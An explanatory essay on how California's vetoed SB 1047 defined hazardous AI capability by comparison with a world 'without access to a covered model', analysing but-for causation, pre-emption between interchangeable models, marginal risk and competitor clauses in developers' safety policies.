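# When a harm would be "significantly more difficult" without an AI model: counterfactual causation and interchangeable systems

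## The California bill and the case of two equivalent models

Senate Bill 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it on May 21 and the Assembly on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, which uses the bill's formal title, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 with the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), and it never became law.

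SB 1047 placed duties concerning catastrophes on the companies that build AI models, both before training and before release. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts the bill with other state efforts on AI, which dealt mostly with outputs such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions (Kohler, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after some amendments.

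The bill applied only to a "covered model". The April 16 print of the California State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the line at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A model trained on less also counted if one would reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. (The final version added a cost threshold of $100 million.)

The bill gave enforcement to the state's Attorney General. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis for a hearing that April, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, deletion of the model, a full shutdown, damages for the people harmed, and a civil penalty. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30% for a repeat violation.

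In the early versions a good deal hung on one more term, "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if somebody could use it to enable a listed catastrophe in a manner "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The list had four entries:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
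- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting autonomously, in a way that would break the criminal law if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model in order to bring it out.

The drafters included the comparison in that definition because a test that asked only whether a model helped would be too broad. People who plan an attack on a power grid also use laptops, search engines and spreadsheets, and nobody wants to classify those as weapons. The model therefore has to make a difference, which can only be judged against a baseline, and it is hard to say what that baseline should be.

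### The but-for test

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Courts used counterfactuals long before anyone wrote a bill about AI, usually through the but-for test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a landlord leaves a staircase dark and a tenant falls. The darkness is a but-for cause if the tenant would not have fallen in good light, but not if they tripped on a shoelace and would have fallen anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* attributes the test's appeal to people's interest, both when explaining events and when assigning blame, in whether an act made any difference to what happened.

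California juries are given the same idea in slightly different words. They decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Under the state's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct does not qualify if "the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". That sentence states the but-for test, but it is optional, and judges omit it in certain cases of multiple causes. The supplement that the Judicial Council of California (2026) issued in July revised the notes to the neighboring instruction on multiple causes but did not change this one. The plaintiff must prove that causation is more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are even.

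The but-for test establishes only what lawyers call cause in fact, which is not enough to make someone liable. Almost everything has a great many such causes, and according to the notes to the California instruction, one could trace them "back to the dawn of humanity". A court therefore also asks whether the defendant should be held responsible for the harm, which is the question of proximate or legal cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman and she died because she refused treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, so the stabbing was a cause in fact. Whether he legally caused her death is a separate question, and scholars disagree about whether it is one of policy or of fact.

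This second stage matters a lot for AI developers because the harm is usually caused more directly by a criminal. Courts in English-speaking countries often relieve an earlier party of liability when a later one, acting freely and with great culpability, causes the harm. A developer might win on that ground even after losing on cause in fact. But this defense works just as well for a developer with no competitors, so it is separate from the puzzle about equivalent models, which arises at cause in fact.

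### Acme and Zenith

The puzzle comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a long reply to the bill's critics published on May 2. He imagines two developers, Acme and Zenith. Acme releases a model that can help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Zenith releases a similar model that can do all the same things. Criminals use both models to cause damage above the bill's $500 million threshold, and they could not have done this without at least one of the models. Each developer argues that without its model, the criminals would have used the other's.

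Each company's excuse is true when considered alone, but if a court accepts both, neither developer counts as a cause of a disaster that required at least one of the two models. Mowshowitz responds, "You need to be able to hold at least one of them liable."

That is an intuition about what the law should say, and some people would reject it. The case establishes a narrower point. Mowshowitz used it to explain why the drafters compared the harm with a world without "a covered model" rather than asking whether the criminals needed the particular model they used. Mowshowitz called this part of the definition the alternative capabilities rule and placed it between two other possible rules. A broader rule would count any model that played a part in the process, which would cover far too much. A narrower rule would count a model only if the harm required that very model, which would let Acme and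 Zenith each point to the other as the alternative.

The two models in this case must be interchangeable, meaning that the same user could do the same harmful task with either one, with about the same difficulty. They need not be identical or equally good at other tasks. The case was hypothetical in May 2024, when Mowshowitz thought that probably no available model was big enough for the bill to cover.

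### Classifying a model and attributing a harm

The case does not match the definition it was meant to illustrate. The word "liable" concerns attribution, in which a court decides who is responsible for an attack on the grid after the damage is done. The bill's drafters wrote the definition of hazardous capability mainly for classification, which meant deciding which models needed precautions before anybody had attacked anything.

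The April print would have let a developer determine, before training, that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety. A model also qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had an exemption, and would be no more capable in general. A developer without an exemption had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. It ran those tests after training and could then claim the exemption if the results allowed.

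Two features of this procedure matter for Acme and Zenith. First, the developer made the determination itself and certified the basis for it under penalty of perjury, so Acme's own lawyers would have been the first to interpret "without access to a covered model." Second, the shortcut could have let Zenith rely on Acme's exemption. If Acme decided that its model was not hazardous because Zenith's was just as good, and Zenith's model was slightly weaker on every benchmark, Zenith could then have claimed an exemption based on Acme's without showing anything about what criminals might do with its own model.

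A regulator can classify both models as hazardous, because calling one hazardous doesn't make the other less so. A court attributing a loss has to decide whether anyone pays for it, who pays, and how much. Classification and attribution also use different counterfactuals. The regulator forecasts a type of event, such as how often groups with a certain level of skill would succeed with a certain model, while the court considers a single successful attack and what those particular criminals would have done without the model they used.

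The bill did not keep the two fully separate. Damages were for harm that had already happened, and the version before the Senate Judiciary Committee required a new state office to draft jury instructions for suits by "individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model", so a jury could well have been given a phrase written for classifying models.

### What "without" takes away

Suppose a household has two cars, a Ford and a Toyota. It may be true that the family could not get to work without a car, which would mean losing both, but false that they could not get to work without the Ford, because they would still have the Toyota.

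"Without access to a covered model" has the same two readings. Each compares the real world with a different imagined one, called a baseline. The this-model baseline removes only the model under examination and leaves other models available. The no-covered-model baseline removes every covered model.

The wording favors the second reading. The definition begins with the capability of "a covered model" and ends with access to "a covered model". A drafter who meant the same model both times would normally have written "the" or "that" at the end. The drafters wrote "that covered model" elsewhere in the April print when they meant the model already under discussion. Mowshowitz also read the clause this way.

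Legal practice tends to favor the first. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court said the but-for test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*). A court looking at Acme would therefore change only Acme's conduct and leave Zenith's model in place.

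Mowshowitz also proposed a third baseline, which would remove only the unsafe models. He proposed it because he worried that covered models might come to help with everything, including payroll and scheduling, so that any crime would be harder without one.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a group wants to attack a power grid. Its chance of success is 2% with no covered model, 4% with an older covered model, N, 20% with Acme's model, and 19% with Zenith's. The example assumes that the group always uses the best model it can get. It measures difficulty by the chance of success, though time or money would also work. The bill's drafters gave no figure for "significantly", so the example uses an invented threshold of at least three times as difficult.

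| Baseline (all figures invented) | Best tool left to the group | Chance of success without Acme | Acme's 20% against that | Verdict on Acme's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This-model | Zenith's model | 19% | 20/19, about 1.05 times | Not hazardous |
| No-covered-model | No covered model | 2% | 20/2, or 10 times | Hazardous |
| Safe-model | Model N | 4% | 20/4, or 5 times | Hazardous |

Acme's model and the group using it are the same in every row, but the model is harmless by one reading and well past the threshold by the other two. The same is true of Zenith's model. With it, the group's chances are 19/20 of what they would be if only that model were removed, 9.5 times what they would be with no covered models, and 4.75 times what they would be with the safe model. Model N only doubles the group's chances compared with a world with no covered models, which is under the threshold, so N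 can count as safe.

The last two rows agree about Acme, but they would disagree about some other models. Suppose the group succeeds 10% of the time with a particular model. That is five times the 2% baseline, which makes the model hazardous, but only two and a half times N's 4%, which does not. The choice between these two baselines changes the result for models of intermediate danger, whereas the this-model baseline classifies even the most dangerous models as not hazardous if each has an equivalent.

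These percentages help classify a model, but a court can't apply them directly to a particular attack. Suppose the group used Acme's model and the attack succeeded. The 19% figure does not settle whether it would also have succeeded with Zenith's. If every attempt that works with Zenith's model would also have worked with Acme's, then 19 out of 20 of Acme's successes would have happened anyway, and Acme's excuse that its model made no difference is valid 95% of the time. If success with one model is unrelated to success with the other, the excuse is valid only 19% of the time, and a court applying the but-for test should usually reject it. Real cases would presumably fall somewhere in between. Mowshowitz avoids this difficulty by supposing that Zenith's model would have worked.

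If that supposition holds, the bill's definition and the but-for test lead to opposite conclusions about Acme's model. Under the most natural reading of the bill, the model is hazardous because it makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, but in court it is not a but-for cause of the attack that criminals carried out with it.

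## Why the but-for test clears both developers

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to explain what causation is. David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. It starts from a relation he called causal dependence, which is the but-for test under a different name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event causally depends on another if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second.

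Lewis also explained what makes such a claim true. He ranked possible worlds, or ways the world might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. Suppose criminals black out a region's power grid with the help of Zenith's model. The claim "without Zenith's model, there would have been no blackout" is true if some world with neither the model nor the blackout is closer to the actual world than any world with the blackout but not the model. As long as Acme offers an equivalent, the claim is probably false, because in the closest world without Zenith's model, the criminals still want to attack the grid and can use Acme's model.

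Lewis knew that an effect does not always depend on its cause. Suppose two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. The first fires and kills the dictator, so the second holds fire. The death did not depend on the first assassin, because the second would have fired instead. It did not depend on the second either, because the second never fired. Yet the first assassin clearly caused the death.

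### Three kinds of attack

The blackout resembles the assassination if the criminals used Zenith's model but would have used Acme's had Zenith's not existed. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm and another would have produced it otherwise. The blackout would still have happened without Zenith's model, because the criminals would have turned to Acme's. Removing Acme's model would change nothing, because nobody used it.

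Suppose instead that the criminals used both models. Each model wrote a complete attack program, and the criminals ran the two programs at the same moment. Nobody has to guess whether the criminals would have switched models, because the second attack was already under way. Either program alone would have cut off the same customers, so the two are duplicate causes. The usual legal example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causation in the law, is two fires that join and burn down a house, each big enough to have done so alone. The but-for test still clears both developers, although courts usually make an exception for duplicate causes and treat both as causes of the harm.

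The puzzle doesn't arise if neither model was enough by itself. If the criminals needed Acme's model to find a flaw in the grid's software and Zenith's to write the program that exploited it, removing either model would have prevented the blackout, so both developers are but-for causes.

An unknown source is a different problem. Suppose the criminals had access to only one of the two models, and used it, but nobody can find out which. Only one developer is then a but-for cause of the blackout, but the victims can't prove which one. If the evidence points equally to both companies, the chance that each caused the blackout is 50%, which is not "more likely than not", so the victims lose to both.

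This could easily happen with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attackers used a particular open-weight model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do with it. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, they must weigh this against the danger that a court will find that choice careless.

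Better evidence would solve the problem of an unknown source, but not the problems of pre-emption and duplicate causes. In those cases, the but-for test would clear both developers even if a court had a recording of every key the criminals pressed. Victims could also face one problem after another. They might spend years tracing an attack to Zenith's model, only for Zenith to reply that the criminals would otherwise have used Acme's.

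Mowshowitz's case is mostly one of pre-emption rather than duplicate causes, even though he says that the criminals use both models. Each developer's excuse is that the criminals *would have* used the other model, which makes sense only if they weren't already using it for the same attack. The most natural reading is that criminals carried out some attacks with Acme's model and others with Zenith's, and that each developer names the other's model as the substitute. The bill's definition could cover this, since it counted the combined damage from several related incidents.

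If there is only one attack and the criminals used Zenith's model, Acme needs no defense, because its model had no part in the attack. Only Zenith has to argue that the criminals would otherwise have switched to Acme's model. If that argument succeeds, neither company is liable.

### The odds that the criminals would have switched

No court can observe what criminals would have done without Zenith's model, so a pre-emption case depends on probabilities. Courts often express the "more likely than not" standard as a likelihood of more than 50%, according to Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009).

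Suppose the evidence suggests that 80% of such attackers would have switched to Acme's model, and that 90% of those who switched would have succeeded. (Both figures are invented.) The chance that the blackout would have happened anyway is then

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72%.

That leaves a 28% chance that the blackout would not have happened without Zenith's model. This is the 20% of attackers who would have given up plus the 8% who would have switched and failed. The victims need more than 50%, so their claim against Zenith fails. If other criminals cause a second blackout with Acme's model, and the same figures apply to switching from Acme's model to Zenith's, the claim against Acme fails too.

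Of a hundred blackouts like this one, about 28 would not have happened without the model the criminals used. If the courts have only these averages as evidence, the victims lose all hundred cases. By the but-for test's own standard, about 72 of those rulings are correct, and the other 28 wrongly favor the developers. Evidence about a particular attack could change the result, for instance if the criminals' messages showed that they had already tried Acme's model and found it useless.

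Zenith can win even if the models aren't perfect substitutes. If 90% of the attackers who switched to Acme's model would have succeeded, the victims lose if at least about 56% would have switched. If 80% would have switched, the victims lose if at least 62.5% of those would have succeeded. A third equivalent model would make the victims' case harder, because attackers who failed with Acme's model could try it.

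Zenith doesn't have to prove the 72% figure, either. The victims have to prove that the true figure is below 50%, and claims about what would have happened are hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's legal article illustrates this with a sailor who drowns after somebody has destroyed the ship's life preserver. Even if it had been there, it's uncertain whether anyone would have thought of it and thrown it far enough in time. Similar doubts about the criminals' second choice would defeat the victims' claim.

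Lewis later extended the theory to events that involve chance, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This doesn't solve the problem of equivalent models. In the earlier example of a group planning to attack a grid, removing Acme's model lowers the chance of success only from 20% to 19%, because Zenith's is still available.

### Removing the carelessness instead of the model

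The switching calculation removes Zenith's model entirely, which is often the wrong comparison in a negligence case. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the court removes only that failure. Robertson describes four steps. The court identifies the injury, then the allegedly negligent conduct. It imagines that conduct corrected just enough to be careful, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided.

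If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the jury has to imagine the same driver going at a safe speed, rather than an empty road. If a manufacturer leaves a warning off a dangerous product, the jury imagines the product with the warning, so a customer who admits to never reading warnings will probably lose.

For Zenith, it depends on what the carelessness was. If releasing the model at all was careless, the court imagines that Zenith never released it, and the earlier calculation stands. But suppose the carelessness was a missing safeguard that would have stopped 70% of such attackers. In the corrected world, the other 30% get past the safeguard and succeed with Zenith's model anyway. The 70% whom it stops can still turn to Acme, which was just as careless, and 72% of them succeed there. The chance that the blackout would have happened anyway is now

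0.30 + (0.70 × 0.72) = 0.804, or about 80%.

The victims are therefore slightly worse off than when the court removed the whole model.

Now suppose Acme had been careful and installed the same safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the same attackers at both companies. If Zenith had been careful too, only the 30% of attackers who could get past the safeguard would have succeeded. So there is a 70% chance that the attack succeeded only because Zenith was careless, and Zenith loses on cause in fact.

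Zenith did the same thing in both versions. It avoids liability in the first because Acme was careless too, and Acme can use Zenith's carelessness as a defense in the same way. While Acme has no safeguard, Zenith avoids liability whether or not it installs one, so the threat of damages gives neither company a reason to install one first. Once one company has the safeguard, the other has a strong reason to install it too.

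Something similar happened in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, an Alabama case from 1928 that Robertson discusses. A company carelessly rented out a car with no working brakes. The driver carelessly failed to press the brake pedal and ran into the plaintiff. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have made a difference alone, because stopping the car required both. The plaintiff sued only the rental company, and the court's reasoning cleared it and would have cleared the driver too.

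William Prosser, who wrote a leading American treatise on torts, thought this result was badly wrong. He suggested treating the lost lawsuit as the injury. If the company had provided working brakes, the plaintiff would have had a good claim against the driver, so the company should pay for destroying that claim. The driver should likewise pay for destroying the claim against the company.

This idea fits Zenith surprisingly well. Suppose the safeguard would have stopped every attacker. If Zenith had been careful, the victims would have either avoided a blackout or suffered one through Acme's model and had a good claim against Acme. Either way, Zenith's carelessness left them worse off. But the argument also applies to Acme. If Acme had been careful, the victims could have won against Zenith, so Acme's carelessness also destroyed a claim. Acme would then have to pay for an attack in which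 nobody used its model, which seems a serious drawback of this solution. Robertson defends the method as a legitimate tool but concedes that few scholars and even fewer judges support it, and a later edition of Prosser's own treatise dropped it.

Acme and Zenith might also disagree with their victims about whether the carelessness was an act or an omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's legal article reports that when two people both wrongly fail to prevent a harm, and either failure would have been enough for it to occur, courts mostly hold neither liable. They hold both liable if the two people acted and either act would have been enough. Victims would therefore do better to complain that the companies released dangerous models than that they failed to install safeguards, even though the same facts could support either description.

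### How Lewis tried to pick out the real cause

Lewis addressed the problem of the assassins by defining causation as a chain of dependence. One event causes another if a series of steps connects them and each step depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin having taken aim. The death depends on that bullet, because by then the second assassin has decided not to fire. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

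The argument needs a rule for imagining the case without the bullet. Lewis held the past fixed up to the moment the bullet is removed, so the first assassin still took aim and the second still stood down. If one could infer from the missing bullet that the first assassin never fired, then the second would have fired, and the chain would break.

Zenith's model seems to pass this test. The attack program depends on Zenith's model, and once the program is running, the blackout depends on the program. No such chain leads from Acme's model to the blackout. But Acme's model is still available the next morning, whereas the second assassin could shoot only during that one public appearance. If the program had failed, the criminals might have started again with Acme's model and caused a blackout a week later. The blackout therefore depends on the program only if the later blackout would have been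 a different event.

In other cases the chain fails completely. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, but the breakage didn't depend on her rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock was right behind. The same would be true if the criminals set off Zenith's program at midnight and Acme's one minute later, when the power was already off.

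In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis wrote that a correct analysis must identify what makes a cause different from its pre-empted alternative. His new theory covered when and how events happen, as well as whether they do. If Suzy throws a little earlier or uses a lighter rock, the bottle breaks a little differently, while small changes to Billy's throw make no difference. Similarly, small changes to Zenith's program would change the blackout, but small changes to Acme's would not.

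Lewis's new theory gives the right answer about the programs but counts too many things as causes elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had described a forest that would have burned in January but burned in February because it rained in December. The rain influenced when and how the forest burned, so the theory counts it as a cause of the fire, though most people would say that it only delayed the fire. Andreas and Guenther (2022) have argued that even sophisticated counterfactual theories fail on some of the standard cases, because the strategy that solves pre-emption and duplicate causes gives wrong answers for others. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on these theories cites a 2021 paper by Northcott which argues that pre-emption does not refute the simple counterfactual idea.

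Most of this disagreement is about how to define a cause. In a clear case of pre-emption, nearly everybody agrees that Zenith's model caused the blackout and Acme's did not. Courts share that view, at least in cases like the one where a fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire reaches it. They hold only the person who started the first fire liable, though neither fire passes the but-for test. It is less clear that they would do the same when the second cause was only a product that the criminals might have chosen. Philosophers agree less about duplicate causes. Lewis thought these were a poor test of any theory because people had no clear judgment about them.

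### Describing the harm in more detail

A lawyer might try to save the but-for test by describing the harm more precisely. Acme's model would have written different code, so *this* attack, with this code, would not have happened without Zenith's. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that many American states have drawn on, the test is also whether the particular harm would have occurred exactly as it did.

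By that standard, Zenith's model is a but-for cause of the blackout, but so is almost everything else the criminals used. Their text editor affected the layout of the code, and their calendar app helped them find a night when they were all free. If the description is detailed enough, even a slow internet connection is a cause, since a faster one would have brought the blackout forward by a few seconds. The bill's drafters tried to avoid this excessive breadth with the comparison in their definition.

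Lewis rejected this solution for a similar reason. Suppose a poison kills more slowly and painfully when taken on a full stomach. If the exact time and manner of the death are part of what has to be explained, the victim's dinner helped cause the death.

A more modest version includes only the time of the harm, so a cause has to make the harm happen sooner than it otherwise would have. This works well enough for two fires that arrive an hour apart, and it would exclude the text editor if using a different one would not have delayed the attack. It would make Zenith a cause if switching to Acme's model would have taken the criminals a month. But switching might take only a few minutes, and then the victims could say only that Zenith's model brought their loss forward by that much. They are suing over the damage, which would have been just as great with somebody else's code.

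### Removing both models at once

The other quick fix is to apply the but-for test to the two developers as a group. The criminals in Mowshowitz's case needed at least one of the models, so Acme and Zenith together were a but-for cause of the harm.

There is a good moral argument for this version. Defendants can routinely benefit from a victim's bad luck, for example if the victim was already ill. But Robertson quotes with approval a torts casebook he co-wrote, which describes letting wrongdoers benefit from one another's bad conduct as "too powerfully unfair to countenance." The ordinary test allows this when it corrects one developer's carelessness and leaves the other's in place. This version removes that excuse by correcting both at once.

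The group needs limits, because removing Acme, Zenith and a nearby bakery would also have prevented the blackout, and nobody thinks the bakery was responsible. One way to exclude the bakery is to require that the harm would return if any one member were put back, which is true only of the two developers. If a third company released an equivalent model, removing Acme and Zenith would no longer be enough to prevent the blackout, and the group would have to include all three companies.

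Even with that limit, the group version doesn't distinguish pre-emption from duplicate causes. Acme belongs to the group whether the criminals ran its program alongside Zenith's or never opened its model. The distinction doesn't matter when a regulator classifies models, but it does when a court has to divide up a loss. If the blackout cost $600 million, knowing that the pair made the difference does not settle whether each company owes $300 million, whether the victims can collect the full amount from either, or whether Zenith owes all of it because the criminals used its model.

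## The view that a developer answers only for what its own model adds

Describing the harm in more detail and removing both models at once are attempts to avoid the but-for test's answer, but one could also accept that answer. If the criminals would have blacked out the grid with Acme's model anyway, then Zenith's model did no extra damage, and perhaps Zenith should not have to pay for the blackout or restrict its model to prevent another one. On this view, the this-model baseline is the right comparison even when models are interchangeable.

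### The case for counting only the difference

The main argument for this view is that a rule should change what happens. In the earlier example, a group's chance of blacking out a grid is 20% with Acme's model, 19% with Zenith's, and 4% with the older model N. Suppose ten such groups try each year and each success costs $600 million (again, invented figures). If anyone can already download Zenith's model, keeping Acme's off the market reduces the expected damage from

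10 × 0.20 × $600 million = $1.2 billion

to

10 × 0.19 × $600 million = $1.14 billion.

Restricting Acme's model saves $60 million a year. If Zenith had never released its model, the same restriction would have saved $960 million, because the groups would have had to fall back on N. Acme's model is equally capable in both cases, but restricting it saves sixteen times as much in the second.

The restriction also has drawbacks. Ball (2024), in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, argued that an early version of SB 1047 would probably make it infeasible to release future foundation models openly, and that regulation does most harm by stopping people from trying new ideas in the market. Such drawbacks are much easier to justify if the restriction prevents $960 million of damage than if it prevents $60 million, though Ball was not writing about baselines.

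But supporters of this view have to count benefits the same way as harms. If Zenith's model is nearly as useful to criminals as Acme's, it is probably nearly as useful to hospitals and accountants, so they also lose little when Acme's is unavailable. An equivalent second model still adds some benefits, such as lower prices and a backup when the first supplier has an outage. Criminals get these benefits too, but a cheaper model may matter more to a small business than to a group planning a $600 million attack.

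The argument also depends on who is making the decision. Acme can't withdraw Zenith's model, so it can reasonably treat that model as given. A regulator with power over both companies can restrict both. If it assesses them one at a time, it finds that restricting Acme's model alone saves $60 million and restricting Zenith's alone saves nothing, even though restricting both saves $960 million.

This problem came up when John Pressman, a critic of the bill, proposed a cost-benefit test based on the extra benefit and harm a release creates. Mowshowitz was open to such a test if developers did it in advance, but he wanted similar models to be considered partly as a group. Otherwise Acme and Zenith would each look beneficial because the other already accounted for the harm.

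### Pope's objection and the marginal-impact duty

The AI researcher Quintin Pope attacked SB 1047 from the other side, arguing that it would blame models that had made nothing worse. He started from an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2023 and supposed that 5% of cybercriminals always use the most capable open model. If they cause 5% of the losses, that model is involved in

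0.05 × $12.5 billion = $625 million

of damage a year. A new model that became the best open one would inherit those users, and with them more than $500 million of damage, even if total losses stayed at exactly $12.5 billion. Pope concluded that the bill could in effect ban any open model that improved on the existing ones.

This reading overstates the bill's reach. The $500 million threshold for cyberattacks applied only to attacks on critical infrastructure, so a year of unrelated phishing scams would not have counted. The bill also imposed duties rather than a ban, although that is less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

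The objection is more interesting as a point about baselines. A new model could add nothing to the damage for two reasons. AI models may barely help these criminals, who might use them only to tidy up their emails. The crimes would then be about as easy with no covered model, and the new model is not hazardous under any baseline. Or models may help a great deal, but the previous best open model helped just as much. The choice of baseline matters only in this second case, where the new model is hazardous under the no-covered-model baseline but not under the this-model baseline. The previous model was then hazardous too, so Pope is objecting to restricting a model when an equally dangerous one is already in circulation.

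A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed that the bill include a duty based on a model's marginal impact. A developer would breach it if training or releasing the model made hazardous capabilities "significantly easier to acquire" than they already were. The commenter thought it was bad design for drafters to keep patching the definition whenever somebody found a new problem case, such as a safe model that became dangerous when combined with another company's unsafe one.

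The proposed duty handles that case well if the safe model comes first. Its release makes nothing easier, and the company that later releases the unsafe model is responsible for the change. But the unsafe model may come first and be useless to attackers until they can combine it with a good general assistant. The company that then releases the assistant makes the attack possible, so it breaches the duty with a model that is harmless by itself. The duty puts all the responsibility on the last developer to release when models are complements, and on the first when they are substitutes, like Acme's and Zenith's.

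### Marginal risk and open-weight models

In AI policy, the risk a model adds to what already exists is called its marginal risk. The term became common in the debate over open-weight models, largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They proposed six steps for assessing a claim that open models are dangerous:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
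2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses against that risk.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For Acme's model, the threat might be a small criminal group attacking a regional grid. The assessor would find out how often such groups succeed with search engines, ordinary hacking tools and closed models, and what the utility already does to stop them. The assessor would then test whether groups with the open model do better against those defenses. If they do, the utility might be able to use the same model to find and fix its flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

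A report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), took a similar approach. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it.

Marginal risk differs from the this-model baseline, though people sometimes equate them, because the second of the six steps removes open models *as a class*. If Acme's and Zenith's models are both open-weight, the comparison removes both, and neither company can argue that the other's model would have made the harm possible anyway. If Zenith's model is closed, it stays in the comparison, and Acme can make that argument. The framework was designed for assessing whether openness adds risk, and it can't be used to determine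 which of two open developers is responsible for the risk they create.

OpenAI made a comparison closer to the this-model baseline before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added at most a little to the biological capabilities already available from other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

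The evidence about what models can do has changed a lot since 2024. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra's capabilities make it hard to argue that AI offers attackers little beyond a search engine, though they do not show how much risk an equivalent open-weight model would add.

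The more basic challenge to marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best available model gives the group a 4% chance of success, and three later releases raise it to 8%, 16% and 32%. Each release only doubles the chance, so none reaches the hypothetical threshold of tripling it, but together they make the group eight times as likely to succeed. (The safe-model baseline has a version of this problem too.) A defender of the marginal view could reply that the grid's security also improves between releases, so the group's chances may not rise that fast. That is a good reason to measure the grid's defenses, but the problem remains if they improve too slowly.

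One way to keep the baseline from rising is to hold it fixed. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended limits on absolute risk above a stated baseline. Its example was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. Under such a limit, a developer can't use the same allowance again for each new model.

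Developers have since adopted fixed baselines for some threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines one risk tier by whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools "available in 2021". For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers what a team could do without the model, and gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

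A rival's release in 2026 can't change what was available in 2021, so Acme's and Zenith's models would both count as dangerous under this test. But almost every new model may eventually count as dangerous too, including those that add nothing to what criminals already have. OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks don't have a baseline year. The lowest tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources might come to include a rival's open-weight model.

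### Competitor clauses in developers' own policies

Comparing a model with a fixed baseline can show that the model is dangerous, but not how strictly its developer should guard it. The largest developers allow themselves to take rivals into account when they decide how strict to be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. It covers the possibility that another developer releases a model with a high or critical level of dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only under these conditions:

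- OpenAI judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025. The first condition is not very demanding because it restates the marginal argument. If a rival's model already gives criminals a 19% chance of success, OpenAI could say that a 20% chance is not a meaningful increase.

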